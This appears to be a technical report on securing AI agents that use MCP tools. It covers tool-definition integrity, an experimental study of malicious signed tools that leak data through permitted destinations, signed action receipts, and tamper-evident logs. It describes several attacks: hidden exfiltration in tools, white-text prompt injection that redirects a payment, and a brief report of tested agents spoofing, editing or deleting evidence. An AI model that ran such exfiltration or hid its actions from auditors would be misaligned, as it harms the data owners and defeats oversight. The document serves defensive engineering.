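In March 2026 Shen and colleagues listed the integrity checks they found missing from MCP. Providers did not sign definitions, and clients neither stored digests of the definitions they had approved nor told the user when one changed. Clients also used the latest version of a server instead of an audited one, and there was no permanent public record of changes. The catalogue recommends adding all of these checks, and mcpseal shows that a company can add at least the stored digests without waiting for the protocol to change.

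The July specification does not close these gaps. Its tool definition has no field for a signature or a digest, and the accompanying list of changes mentions neither. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show which tools they expose to the model. Even with both recommendations in place, a person can still approve an altered tool, because nothing shows them what the definition used to be.

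A proposal numbered SEP-1766 would make servers publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool. It was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that had decided to build the feature early. Published digests would make it easier to compare tool definitions, but a dishonest server would publish a correct digest of its new definition, so the client would still have to keep the old digest itself. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft revised in August, goes further by adding signatures over the full definition, along with signed messages. Clients and servers that do not support the scheme work as before, which makes it easier to adopt, but a company that wants protection must configure its client to refuse unsigned definitions.

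MCP also has a public registry where developers list their servers. According to the registry's documentation, publishers must prove through GitHub, DNS or an HTTP challenge that they control the namespace, the prefix of the server's name. If the server comes as a package on npm, a large library of JavaScript code, the name inside the package must also match the registry entry. Anyone publishing under the payment firm's name would therefore need access to the firm's account or domain.

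The registry checks names, but not what the server does. It leaves code scanning to package libraries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its listings. According to the publishing guide, if a server runs only at a remote address, the registry does not verify that the publisher controls that address. An entry under the payment firm's name is evidence of who wrote the entry, but the company still has to find out who runs the machine that will receive its payment orders.

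### Valid signatures on malicious releases

For tools that run locally, the usual remedy is a signed package. The best-known failure of that remedy involved XZ Utils, a compression library that most Linux systems include. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a back door in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 that could have let an attacker into affected machines through their remote-login service. The signatures on those releases verified correctly because one of the project's own maintainers, using the name Jia Tan, had signed them after about two years of apparently useful work. Part of the attack was in a build script that appeared in the release archives but not in the public source repository, so comparing the two could have exposed it.

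In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built MCP tools with the same property and measured which defences stopped the tools from leaking data. Their attacker controls everything in the release, including its dependencies and updates. The publisher's signature stays valid, and the tool does its advertised job.

Their main example is a tool the accounts agent could use, since many invoices arrive as scans. It reads text from scanned documents using an outside text-recognition service. The company lets that service see invoices but not personnel files. The tool runs as one continuous process, as local MCP servers usually do. On the first call, it handles a salary sheet and secretly keeps a copy. On the third, it sends the service an invoice, which is allowed, but adds the salary sheet to the same request. An attacker who can read what the service receives then has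 the salary data.

In the first experiment, Aun and colleagues tested this tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source defence that Meta released in May 2026. MCPGuard-Dynamic uses Linux kernel controls to limit which files a tool can read and which destinations it can contact. They wrote policies that allowed only what a six-call session needed, and put random marker strings in the protected documents to detect leaks. They ran each combination three times.

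| Hidden behaviour | Signature check and pinned publisher key | MCPGuard, two strongest settings |
|---|---|---|
| Sends documents straight to an unlisted host | Leaked in 3 of 3 | Leaked in 0 of 3 |
| Adds earlier documents to a permitted request | Leaked in 3 of 3 | Leaked in 3 of 3 |

The experiment pins the publisher's key, so the client accepts any update signed with that key. In MCPGuard's own test program, the second attack also succeeded in every trial under all seven of its configurations. Three trials per combination are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, but they show that the route exists and that no configuration blocked it. Aun and colleagues do not call this a bug, because MCPGuard controls where a process may send data and the text-recognition service was on the list of allowed destinations.

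In a larger test, a language model wrote 92 altered versions of a note-reading tool. With no defence present, 91 of them worked like the original while leaking a marker. Of these, 71 sent the data to an attacker's host and 20 sent it to a host that the policy allowed. A list of permitted destinations, the type of control MCPGuard uses, stopped all 71 and none of the 20. The list therefore stopped 78% of the working attacks, but that figure depends on how many of each type the model happened to write. An attacker who knew about the list would send the data to a permitted host.

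Inspecting releases before approval did not solve the problem either. Aun and colleagues wrote 52 releases by hand, each with hidden code. An automated scan flagged only one of them after the team disguised the code, and a three-call trial with decoy data flagged 28. Several of the releases the trial missed stay dormant at first or wait for a particular marker in a document.

### Limiting the data a tool can leak

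Neither a signature nor inspection can establish whether a tool is honest, so Aun and colleagues limit what a dishonest tool can reveal. Their method, germline execution, starts the tool once without any user data and keeps that clean process as a template. For each call, the system makes one or more disposable copies of the template and gives each copy only the documents that its destination may see. A trusted program, the broker, carries all requests to the outside and destroys the copies when the call ends.

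Suppose a single call involves both an invoice and a salary sheet. The agent is allowed to see both, but the text-recognition service is allowed to see only the invoice. One copy of the tool gets only the invoice and can reach the service. A second copy gets both documents and returns its answer to the agent. If the second copy tries to contact the service, the broker compares its request with the first copy's but does not deliver it. The hidden routine still runs in both copies, but it can't leak the salary sheet because the copy that receives the sheet can send data only to the agent.

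The main test ran 51 attack cases three times each, giving 153 runs per defence. The first four rows of the table add one protection at a time. The fifth row shows germline execution with one part removed (an ablation), so that a single disposable copy gets all the documents.

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| With labels that restrict where tool replies may go | 108 (70.6%) |
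| With limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| With a fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution without separate copies | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

In six of the 114 runs in the first row, the agent itself passed on the protected data, so the hidden code accounts for 108. Restricting destinations and restarting the process bring the biggest improvements. Restarting erases documents kept from earlier calls, but it cannot separate two documents that belong to the same call, and some attacks exploit that. One release in the collection differed from its harmless predecessor only by using a newer, compromised version of a dependency. It leaked in all three runs even with limits on files and destinations.

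Aun and colleagues wrote the collection behind these percentages themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real tools steal data. The zero covers only leaks that their detector could recognise, though it decoded several common disguises. In a further test, the model Qwen3-32B chose the tool calls for seven document tasks. It completed all seven, and they reported no leaks. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took about 97.

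For stronger assurance they offer a proof. It states that the requests reaching a destination d depend only on five things:

requests to d = F(m, X, s, t, R)

Here m is public information about the call, X is the set of documents that d may see, s is state saved from earlier calls under the same restrictions, t is a fixed clock value and random seed, and R is the replies that the copy may receive. F stands for whatever the tool does, and it can be any program at all. The salary sheet is not among its inputs, so no disguise or encoding can get it into the result. The proof needs these assumptions:

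- Copies run one at a time and can communicate only through the broker. The proof ignores timing, so a tool might still signal something by when it sends a request.
- The clean process contains no user data and depends only on the release.
- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the policy and the signature check all work correctly, and the broker sends each request only to its named destination.
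- Function names, arguments, document names and labels are public. Secrets travel only as labelled documents.
- A reply from an outside host counts as data that may contain anything the host was allowed to see.

A sixth assumption, that the system controls the tool's clock and random numbers, matters only for the evidence described below.

Some of these assumptions would be hard to meet in the accounts department. A call to pay_supplier normally carries the account number and amount as arguments, and the proof treats arguments as public, so the company would have to rework the tool to pass them as a labelled document. The third assumption fails on a compromised host, where an attacker can alter the broker. The system also cannot copy a tool that runs on somebody else's machine, so it puts cautious labels on that tool's replies instead. In one test, these labels blocked three public posts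 by a benign tool, while ordinary labels blocked one.

The proof also covers only data disclosure. A payment tool that used only the invoice but sent the 4,800 euros to the wrong account would still satisfy it. Aun and colleagues leave harmful actions to other controls, such as a gateway that checks each payment against a list of approved accounts.

Germline execution also makes the signature useful for holding a publisher to account. When two copies send different requests to the same destination, the system records the release's digest, the inputs and both sets of requests. A third party with the same signed release and documents can then run the release again with and without the secret document. If the release otherwise behaves the same on every run, and its requests differ only when the secret is present, this proves that the code lets the secret influence what it sends. In the main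 test, four releases triggered such a record in each of their three runs. Repeat runs confirmed a violation for three of them and showed that the fourth difference came from saved state. Most of the attacks left no record because no copy held anything it could leak. Even a confirmed record does not prove a past theft, because the digest identifies the code but does not authenticate the inputs supplied with it.

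## Signed records of single actions

Signed manifests and pinned tool definitions establish what the company approved before the agent started work. A dispute is more likely to be about a payment the agent made afterwards, so the company also needs receipts. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a small receipt format. It is an Internet-Draft and has no formal status as a standard, but it is complete enough to follow one payment through it from start to finish.

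### From the payment call to the receipt

The model reads the invoice for forty chairs and requests a call to pay_supplier, with 4,800 euros and account 4417 (a short number, for the example). The gateway checks the call against company policy and forwards it to the payment server, which replies that it has accepted the order. The recorder then:

1. fills in the receipt's fields;
2. writes them as one exact sequence of bytes;
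3. signs those bytes with its private key;
4. adds its public key and the signature, and appends the result to a file as a single line.

Sahu requires an identifier for the action, the kind of action, its details (params), whether it succeeded, and the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. The agent and user are optional. Every receipt after the first also contains the digest of the line before it. For this payment the recorder signs the following bytes, where h1 is the invoice's digest and h6 is the previous line's:

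```
{"step_id":"0412","action_id":"pay_supplier","params":{"account":"4417","amount_cents":480000,"currency":"EUR","invoice":"h1"},"success":true,"ts_ms":1788256800000,"actor":{"agent":"accounts-agent","user":"clerk-7"},"prev_hash":"h6"}
```

The signature algorithm is Ed25519, whose signatures take 64 bytes. A rival draft, Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026), recommends ML-DSA-65 for new systems because it should withstand quantum computers. Its signatures take 3,309 bytes each, or about 3.3 gigabytes for a million receipts.

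The fields in a receipt determine which disputes it can settle. If params contained only the currency, an auditor could not tell a payment of 4,800 euros from one of 48,000. With h1 in the receipt, an investigator can find the document that led to the payment. The company could also include m, the digest of the agent's manifest, to link the payment to an approved version.

It would have to put m inside params, because the signature does not cover the extra fields that Sahu allows elsewhere in a receipt, and verifiers ignore them. Someone with access to the file could add "approved_by":"CFO" to a line, and its signature would still verify. The digest in the next receipt would expose the edit, unless the edited receipt was the newest one. A person reading the raw file could easily mistake the addition for signed content. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) avoids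 this by treating a receipt with any unknown field as malformed.

The recorder cannot fill in the "success" field until the payment server replies. If the host loses power just before the reply arrives, the company has paid and has no receipt. The recorder can write one receipt before the call and another after it, so that a crash between them still leaves the first.

### Checking a receipt

For each line of the file, Sahu's verifier:

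1. parses the line as JSON, a common text format for data;
2. checks that the required fields are present and of the right type;
3. rebuilds the signed bytes from the fields;
4. verifies the signature with the public key in the receipt;
5. compares prev_hash with the digest of the line before;
6. checks that the public key is the trusted key for the expected signer.

The first five steps use nothing from outside the file, so a fraudster could invent a month of payments, sign them with a new key pair and pass all five. Sahu therefore makes the sixth compulsory. Farley forbids verifiers to accept a key from inside a receipt unless an outside source authenticates it, a rule added after a public test of an earlier revision revealed the gap. Farley calls a signature that verifies under an attacker's key "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance.

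Sahu also provides test vectors, worked examples that programmers can use to check their software. The private key is the byte 01 repeated 32 times. The first receipt records a gateway's decision that publishing a software package needs approval, and the second, dated twelve seconds later, records an approval by Alice. Both have "success" set to true, although neither records that anyone published the package. The stored line of the first receipt lists its details in the order rule_id, tier, class, but the signed bytes have them in alphabetical order, so a verifier that does not sort them will reject a genuine receipt. For the third vector, Sahu changes "alice" to "mallory" in the first receipt. A correct verifier then reports a bad signature on line 1 and a broken link on line 2.

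None of the three vectors tests the sixth step, so a verifier that skipped it would still produce every expected result. Programmers can easily add a test, since the private test key is publicly known, by giving the verifier the company's trusted key and Sahu's first receipt, which it must reject. Sahu reports four independent verifiers, but that count seems generous because the fourth is a set of extra modes in the command-line auditor already counted in the first.

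### Why the exact bytes matter

A signature covers bytes, and JSON lets programs write the same data in many ways, such as by adding spaces, reordering fields or writing 4800 as 4800.0. The signer and verifier therefore need rules that always give the same bytes for the same data, called canonicalisation. Sahu puts the outer fields in a fixed order and sorts the names inside `params`. Farley, Toraman and several others use RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which removes spaces, sorts names at every level, and allows only one way of writing each number and string.

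Fractions cause trouble because computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which programming languages print differently. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a draft scheme that signs a whole session at once, hashes each action's timestamp as floating-point text. When a timestamp falls on an exact second, Python prints 1710252645.0 and JavaScript prints 1710252645, so verifiers written in the two languages would get different digests for the same action. Sahu advises using whole numbers in a stated unit, which is why the payment receipt contains 480000 cents.

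Unicode can encode the letter é as one character or as an e followed by a combining accent. The two forms look identical but have different bytes. If the supplier is called Léman Chairs and a database converts one form to the other, the signature on a genuine receipt will fail. Toraman lets operators choose whether a verifier converts such text to a standard form, and warns that the setting can turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass.

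CBOR, a binary data format, also allows several encodings of the same value. Its standard, RFC 8949, includes rules for deterministic encoding, such as always using the shortest form.

| | RFC 8785 JSON | Deterministic CBOR |
|---|---|---|
| Readable without a decoder | Yes | No |
| Order of names | By 16-bit Unicode units | By encoded bytes, so shorter names come first |
| 4800 and 4800.0 | Both become 4800 | Stay different: 19 12 C0 and F9 6C B0 |
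| Whole numbers | Exact up to about 9 × 10¹⁵ | Exact up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Two spellings of é | Stay different | Stay different |

CBOR is more compact than JSON and encodes whole numbers and floating-point numbers differently, so both sides must agree which kind an amount is. JSON suits systems that already exchange it, as MCP does. Toraman uses both, wrapping a JSON receipt in a separately signed CBOR envelope. The envelope's header identifies Ed25519 by the number −19, which can take one byte or two in CBOR. Toraman's software rejects the two-byte version.

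Canonicalisation can also affect security. The JSON standard only recommends that names within an object be unique. If a receipt contains amount_cents twice, the verifier might use the first value while the auditor's viewer uses the last. The signature would then be valid for 480000 while the auditor's screen showed 4800000. RFC 8785 forbids duplicate names, but the parser must reject them for the rule to be enforced.

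Specifications can be ambiguous. In one revision of Farley's draft, one section required the signer to sign the canonical bytes, and another required a signature over a digest of them. Programs that followed different sections would have rejected each other's genuine receipts. A reviewer later found more contradictions by building a separate verifier. Toraman reports that the project's Python and TypeScript verifiers agreed on 99 successful checks, but points out that the Python version was written against the TypeScript one, so both may share a misreading of the specification.

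Exact hashing rules don't protect the fields they omit. Stone's formula hashes seven fields for each action, but not the tool's inputs or outputs. Someone could change the recorded payment from 4,800 euros to 480, and Stone's verification procedure would still pass, despite the draft's claim that it detects a change to any field. Stone also puts a verification script in the same archive as the evidence. A forger could replace the script with one that always prints a pass, so an auditor should use a separate copy.

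### Who should sign

A language model holds no key, so other software has to sign on the agent's behalf. The options differ in who controls the key and how much of the call the signer observes.

| Signer | What a valid signature shows | Who could still lie |
|---|---|---|
| Agent process, with the key within reach of the model's tools | The agent's key signed this account | The operator, any code in the process, or an injected instruction |
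| Harness, with the key out of the model's reach | The harness's key signed its account of a call | The operator, or an intruder on the host |
| Gateway | The gateway's key signed its account of a call that reached it | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Tool server | The provider's key signed its account of a request | The provider |
| Both ends of the call | Two keys signed matching accounts | Both parties together, or one party with both keys |

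In *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), the agent signs with its own private key. This is risky if the model can run commands, because an instruction hidden in a document might get it to read the key file or sign a record of something that never happened. Sahu instead gives the key to an enforcement point beside the agent. In the accounts example, this could be the harness or the gateway.

The harness can record more than a gateway because it also has the prompt and the model's exact reply. A gateway on another machine can record only the call and the response to it, but an intruder who takes over the harness cannot use the gateway's key. However, a call that bypasses the gateway leaves no receipt.

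The payment firm's signature is the most useful to the company, because the company could not have made it. If the firm signs "received an order for 4,800 euros to account 4417", it will struggle to later claim that the order was for 48,000. The firm knows nothing about the invoice, though, so its receipt can't show whether the order was right.

To match two receipts for the same call, an auditor needs a value that appears in both. Farley proposes a digest of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions required and the time. This list omits the amount and account, so an order for 4,800 euros and an altered one for 48,000 could have the same digest. Two recorders using their own clocks would also get different digests for the same call. Having both ends sign a digest of the exact request body would be safer, as long as the gateway forwards the body unchanged.

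Even matching receipts are weak evidence if one party controls both keys. Toraman advises verifiers to compare the keys themselves, because someone can register one key under two names. Two different keys can also belong to the same organisation, and the verifier must find that out from its own records.

### Signed requests and signed permission

The payment firm wants evidence before it moves the money, but a receipt comes only afterward. RFC 9421, an IETF standard from 2024, specifies how to sign a web request. The sender lists the parts it is signing, such as the method, the destination and a digest of the body, and signs a text built from them. The server rebuilds that text from the request it received and checks the signature with a trusted key.

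MCP puts a call's arguments in the request body, and the signature covers the body only if the sender includes the body's digest in what it signs. If the harness signs only the method and destination, a program between the harness and the server can change 4,800 to 48,000 in the order without invalidating the signature. The server must recompute the digest from the body it receives and compare it with the signed one. Signing the destination stops anyone from reusing the order at another service. A creation time, an expiry time and a one-time value can stop someone from submitting the order twice to the same server, but only if the server stores the one-time values it has accepted.

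A valid request signature shows that the company's key signed this order for this server. It doesn't show who in the company gave the agent permission. Signed delegation can add that. The finance director might sign a statement allowing the holder of the harness's key to pay approved suppliers up to 5,000 euros per invoice until 31 December. The payment firm then checks:

- the director's signature, with a trusted key;
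- that the key named in the statement signed the request;
- that the payment is within the limits;
- that the permission has not expired and the director has not withdrawn it.

The firm needs current information for the last check, which the signed statement cannot contain. A monthly spending limit would have the same problem, because a signature on the permission does not show how much the agent has already spent. In *Individual Submission*, a message to an IETF mailing list, Nelson proposes publishing delegation receipts in a log before the agent starts work, so that the operator cannot invent the permission afterwards.

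*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) describes a protocol in which an authorised person approves one specific action. The approval can be used only once, and whoever starts the action may not approve it.

A receipt that only names an approver is much weaker than this. In Sahu's second test vector, the approver is Alice but the gateway's key signed the record, so an auditor can conclude that the gateway's key signed a statement about Alice's approval. To show that Alice's key approved the action, the company needs a signature made with a key that the gateway does not hold. Toraman adds that even that signature would not establish that Alice was holding the device, or that she read and understood what it displayed.

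### What the company can still deny

Sharif offers signatures for "non-repudiation", which usually means that a signer cannot later deny having signed. An agent cannot be sued, so the company's denial is the one that matters. The company might say that an intruder used the recorder's key, and the strength of that argument depends on how secure the host was. It might also accept that its recorder signed the record but dispute what the signature implies.

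A receipt is stronger evidence against the signer than for the signer. If the company's own receipt shows an order for 48,000 euros, the payment firm can use it against the company. If the receipt shows 4,800 euros, the firm can reply that the company controls the recorder and could have signed any figure, so the company needs a record signed by the firm or the bank.

The action may also never have taken effect. Farley warns that a decision to allow a call is not evidence that the tool ran. In Toraman's format, the verdict EXECUTED means only that the system sent or attempted the call. If the payment server accepted the order at ten o'clock and the bank refused the transfer at two because the account had closed, the earlier receipt would still have "success" set to true and its signature would still verify.

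The signature also doesn't prove that the time in a receipt is correct, since that time comes from the recorder's host. An outside timestamping service can help. Under RFC 3161, it receives a digest, adds the time and signs both. A token dated Tuesday noon shows that the receipt existed by then, but the recorder could still have written it that morning and dated it Monday. Asqav, an open-source product described in Help Net Security's *Asqav*, adds such a token to every signature. It can also sign offline and synchronise later, but those receipts cannot get an outside timestamp until the connection returns. The product's author says that omitting an entry breaks the chain, but this is true only if the recorder wrote the entry and later entries refer to it.

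The receipt names clerk-7 as the user, but the recorder fills in that name, and Sahu describes it as attribution, not authentication. Clerk-7 may not have wanted the payment. They might have started the agent in the morning and never seen the invoice.

### A valid receipt for a fraudulent payment

Suppose an attacker gets into the supplier's email account and adds a line of white text to the invoice, giving 9902 as the supplier's new account number. The clerk opens the PDF and sees only the usual account number. The model also reads the white text and requests a payment of 4,800 euros to 9902.

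The gateway's policy allows payments of up to 5,000 euros, so it forwards the call. The harness signs the request correctly, and the finance director's delegation appears to cover it, because nobody compares the account with the supplier's record. The payment server accepts the order. The recorder writes a receipt in the same form as the genuine one, but with 9902 in place of 4417, and all six of Sahu's checks pass.

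As with the hidden instruction about the list of payees, the receipt accurately records what the agent did, so stronger cryptography would not help. An investigator can still use the receipt's digest of the invoice to find the altered PDF, and its account number to trace the payment.

The company needs a check on the payment's content to stop it, such as a gateway's list of approved accounts that the model cannot edit. Having a clerk approve each payment would also work if the screen showed the account number and the clerk compared it with the supplier's file every time.

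### Digests of guessable values

The company may not want every auditor to see whom it pays and how much. To protect privacy, Sharif's format records only the SHA-256 digest of a tool call's arguments, not the arguments themselves. Sahu also recommends recording digests of sensitive content. Hashing hides short or predictable values poorly, because anyone who sees the digest can hash guesses until one matches.

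A computer that tried ten million digests a second could test all one million possible amounts from one cent to 10,000 euros in a tenth of a second. If the digest also covered the account number, and the attacker had a list of 300 likely suppliers, testing all 300 million combinations would take thirty seconds. A long invoice is harder to guess from its digest, but anyone who already has a copy of the invoice can confirm that the company processed it.

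The remedy is to hash each value together with a salt, a random string that the company keeps secret. Farley's draft has an optional mode that does this:

digest = SHA-256(00 || JCS({name, salt, value}))

The byte 00 marks the input as a single field, and JCS denotes the canonical JSON form defined in RFC 8785. The salt must have at least 16 random bytes. Even at that length, an attacker would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for each guessed amount. The recorder hashes the fields' digests together in pairs until one remains, then signs a receipt containing that final digest. To reveal the amount to an auditor, the company provides the field's name, value and salt, and the few other digests needed to recompute the final one.

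Each field needs its own salt. If the fields shared a salt, an auditor who received it to check the amount could also use it to guess the account number. The company also has to store the salts separately from the receipts it hands out. If it loses a salt, it can no longer prove what the matching digest stood for.

Farley's draft also has an optional field that undermines this protection, because it can hold a plain digest of a tool's input and a preview of the input's first 256 characters. A payment order would probably fit in the preview, even though the draft forbids putting tool arguments in receipts.

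### Status of the competing drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and each version lasts at most six months unless its author replaces it. The receipt drafts are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed, and its public tracker lists those by Toraman, Farley and Sharif as outside any of its publication streams. Toraman and Sharif label theirs "Standards Track", which is the status they hope to reach. Gomes Marques, who also wrote Asqav, proposes another rival draft in *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (2026), as does Emirdag in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (2026).

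| Draft | Version dated | Printed expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 29 March 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| Emirdag | 13 April 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Toraman | 15 August 2026 | 16 February 2027 |
| Sahu | 16 August 2026 | 17 February 2027 |
| Farley | August 2026 | 2 March 2027 |
| Gomes Marques | 31 August 2026 | 4 March 2027 |

By 7 October 2026, the listed version of Sharif's draft had expired, and Stone's, from March, had also reached the six-month limit. Expiry doesn't affect existing signatures, but it means that nobody has committed to maintaining the text.

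Toraman builds on RFC 9943, in which the IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) published an architecture for logs of signed statements. The group's page, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, lists several agent formats as related drafts, but this does not mean the group has adopted them. A request for a separate session, IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, set aside 45 minutes to discuss a proposed charter. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), revised on 7 September, describes a broader design. According to Sahu, the earlier version did not specify a record format.

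These formats sign different bytes, so a verifier for one will generally reject receipts in another. A company that adopts one now should archive the exact draft version and the verifier's source code with its receipts, since an auditor may need both long after the draft expires.

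## Logs that reveal later changes

A signed receipt is evidence of one action, but anyone who can delete files can delete it. An auditor who gets 411 valid receipts for June cannot tell from their signatures whether there used to be 412. The company, an intruder or even the agent might want a receipt to disappear. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in transcripts, according to Brömme (2026) in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*.

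A log can reveal later changes if the recorder links the receipts to one another and someone outside the company keeps a digest of the whole log.

### A chain of four records

In a hash chain, record rᵢ joins its own content xᵢ to the digest of the record before it:

rᵢ = xᵢ || dᵢ₋₁

dᵢ = H(rᵢ)

The first record has no predecessor, so d₀ is a row of zeros. Brian Kuan's open-source recorder for agents, *halo-record*, follows this rule with SHA-256 and the canonical JSON of RFC 8785. Suppose the accounts agent's log contains four records:

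| Record | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice arrives | d₀ | d₁ |
| 2 | Manager approves a deposit of 480 euros | d₁ | d₂ |
| 3 | Agent orders a payment of 4,800 euros | d₂ | d₃ |
| 4 | Payment server accepts the order | d₃ | d₄ |

To hide the mistake, a clerk changes 480 to 4,800 in record 2. The edited record has a new digest, d₂′, but record 3 still contains d₂, so a verifier finds a broken link between them. The clerk can repair it by writing d₂′ into record 3. That changes record 3's digest to d₃′ and breaks the link to record 4, so the clerk writes d₃′ into record 4. Record 4's digest becomes d₄′, but no later record contains the old one, so the whole file passes verification.

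Rebuilding a chain takes very little time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a measured median of about 48 microseconds to write one chained record. At that speed, the clerk could rebuild 100,000 records in about five seconds.

*halo-record* deliberately uses no secret keys so that anyone can check a log. As a result, anyone who can write to the file, including the clerk, can also rebuild the chain. If the recorder signs each record, the clerk's edit invalidates the signature on record 2, and the clerk cannot make a new one without the private key. The chain adds protection against deletion and reordering, which leave the individual signatures valid. But the company controls the recorder, so it can still sign a new version of the whole log at any time.

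The company could not do this undetected if an auditor had written down d₄ the week before. That digest depends, through the links, on every byte of all four records, so the auditor can recompute the chain from the company's file and compare the result with the note.

### One record out of eight

To check record 2 against d₄, the auditor needs records 2, 3 and 4. In a log of a million receipts, checking an early payment this way would require nearly all of them, including many that concern other suppliers. Checking a record in a Merkle tree takes far less data. The tree is built by hashing each record, then repeatedly hashing the digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

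Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define a tree for public logs of the certificates that websites use. They put the byte 00 before each record and 01 before each pair of digests:

Lᵢ = H(00 || rᵢ)

N = H(01 || left || right)

For eight records, the tree looks like this:

```
                     root
              /                \
         N1234                  N5678
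         /    \                 /    \
      N12      N34           N56      N78
      / \      / \           / \      / \
    L1   L2  L3   L4       L5   L6  L7   L8
```

Suppose the auditor wants to check record 6 and already has the root from an independent source. The company hands over the record and three digests: L5, N78 and N1234. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor uses it as follows:

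1. L6 = H(00 || r₆)
2. N56 = H(01 || L5 || L6)
3. N5678 = H(01 || N56 || N78)
4. root = H(01 || N1234 || N5678)

If the last value equals the root the auditor already had, record 6 was in the log when somebody computed that root. The proof takes 96 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one digest, so a log of a million records needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes. The auditor must also know the record's position and the size of the tree, which determine whether each digest goes on the left or the right.

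The prefixes 00 and 01 prevent anyone from passing off a record as a pair of digests. Bitcoin's tree has no such prefixes, and a 64-byte Bitcoin transaction is the same length as two digests. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* describes an attack, discovered in 2017, that exploits this. With a great deal of computation, an attacker can create a transaction that can also be read as an interior node, then use it to make a simple wallet program accept false proof that a block includes a payment.

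### The repeated last leaf

Three records don't divide into pairs, so Bitcoin hashes the last one with itself. Records A, B and C therefore give the same root as A, B, C and C. If C is a receipt for a payment of 4,800 euros, a log with one such payment has the same root as a log with two, and an auditor who holds only the root cannot tell which log is genuine.

In Bitcoin, an attacker could repeat the last transaction of a valid block and send the altered block to another computer on the network. That computer would reject the altered block and remember its digest as invalid, then refuse the genuine block because it has the same digest. Developers fixed the flaw after somebody reported it in 2012, and as far as Bitcoin Optech knows, nobody had exploited it. A 2016 release reintroduced a variation of the flaw, and developers fixed another variation in 2023.

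A list can keep the same Merkle root even when more than one record is repeated at its end. Bitcoin ABC's *merkle.cpp*, a source file from a currency related to Bitcoin, warns designers that the lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 6 produce the same root. The program rejects any list that would make it hash two identical digests together.

Laurie and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by never repeating a leaf. For n records, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than n, and the right branch takes the rest. For example, seven records split into four and three, then the three split into two and one. The number of records alone determines the shape of the tree, so a log operator who signs that number together with the root makes the list's length unambiguous.

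The Agent Flight Recorder repeats the last leaf when the number of records is not a power of two. This happens in every standard batch, which contains 100 records. A verifier who checked only the root would not notice a repeated record, but one who checked each record's counter and link to its predecessor would.

### Missing endings and forked histories

If the company deletes record 4 from the chain of four, the other three still link correctly, and d₃ looks like the digest of a complete log. This kind of deletion, called truncation, also works on a Merkle tree, because the first three records have a valid root of their own. Only someone who has record 4, or a digest that depends on it, can tell that the log used to be longer.

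The company could also keep two logs. Suppose a payment goes wrong. The company's internal rules require the manager's approval, so it shows its auditor a log in which the manager approved the payment. It shows the payment firm a log without that approval and demands a refund for an unauthorised order. Both logs share the same early records, link correctly and are signed with the recorder's key. Neither the auditor nor the payment firm can detect this fork alone. If they compare the signed digests for the same record number and find different values, they can prove to anyone that the recorder's key was used to sign conflicting histories.

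### Where to keep the outside digest

An anchor gives readers something to compare the company's file with, but the protection depends on who keeps it.

| Where the digest goes | Removed ending | Two histories |
|---|---|---|
| A timestamping service that returns a token to the company | Undetected if the company discards its latest token | Undetected, since the service will timestamp both |
| A witness | Detected if the removed records predate the last anchor | Detected if both readers consult the same witness |
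| A transparency log | Same | Detected if both readers see the same version of that log |
| A public blockchain | Same | Detected if both readers know which anchors belong to the company |

A timestamp still helps against backdating, because the company cannot write a log in September and get a token for it dated June unless it controls the timestamping service. In RFC 3161, *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, Adams (2001) expects that some organisations will want such a service for internal use. A token from an internal service is weak evidence for a customer.

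*halo-record* can send a witness the number of records and the latest digest to store, without sending the records' content. Suppose the witness stores a count of 412 and the matching digest at noon on Tuesday. If the company presents 411 records on Friday, or 412 with a different final digest, a customer who asks the witness will find the discrepancy. A witness that the company runs is useful to the company but gives that customer no new reason for trust. The witness's copy also won't reveal that the company deleted a record written at 12:05 if the deletion happened before the next anchor, when the witness receives a new count and digest.

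The software's command for checking a log against a witness returns a "completeness verdict", a term that overstates what the check can show. The check can detect the loss of a record only if the witness counted it, and the witness's count leaves out any record that the recorder never wrote.

With a plain chain, the witness also cannot tell whether a new digest extends the old log or belongs to a rewritten one, unless it receives all the records in between. A Merkle tree allows a short consistency proof instead. Suppose the witness has the root for the first six records and now receives the root for eight. The company adds three digests: N56, N78 and N1234. The witness computes:

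old root = H(01 || N1234 || N56)

new root = H(01 || N1234 || H(01 || N56 || N78))

If both results match, the first six records are the same in both trees. For a million records, such a proof contains at most 21 digests.

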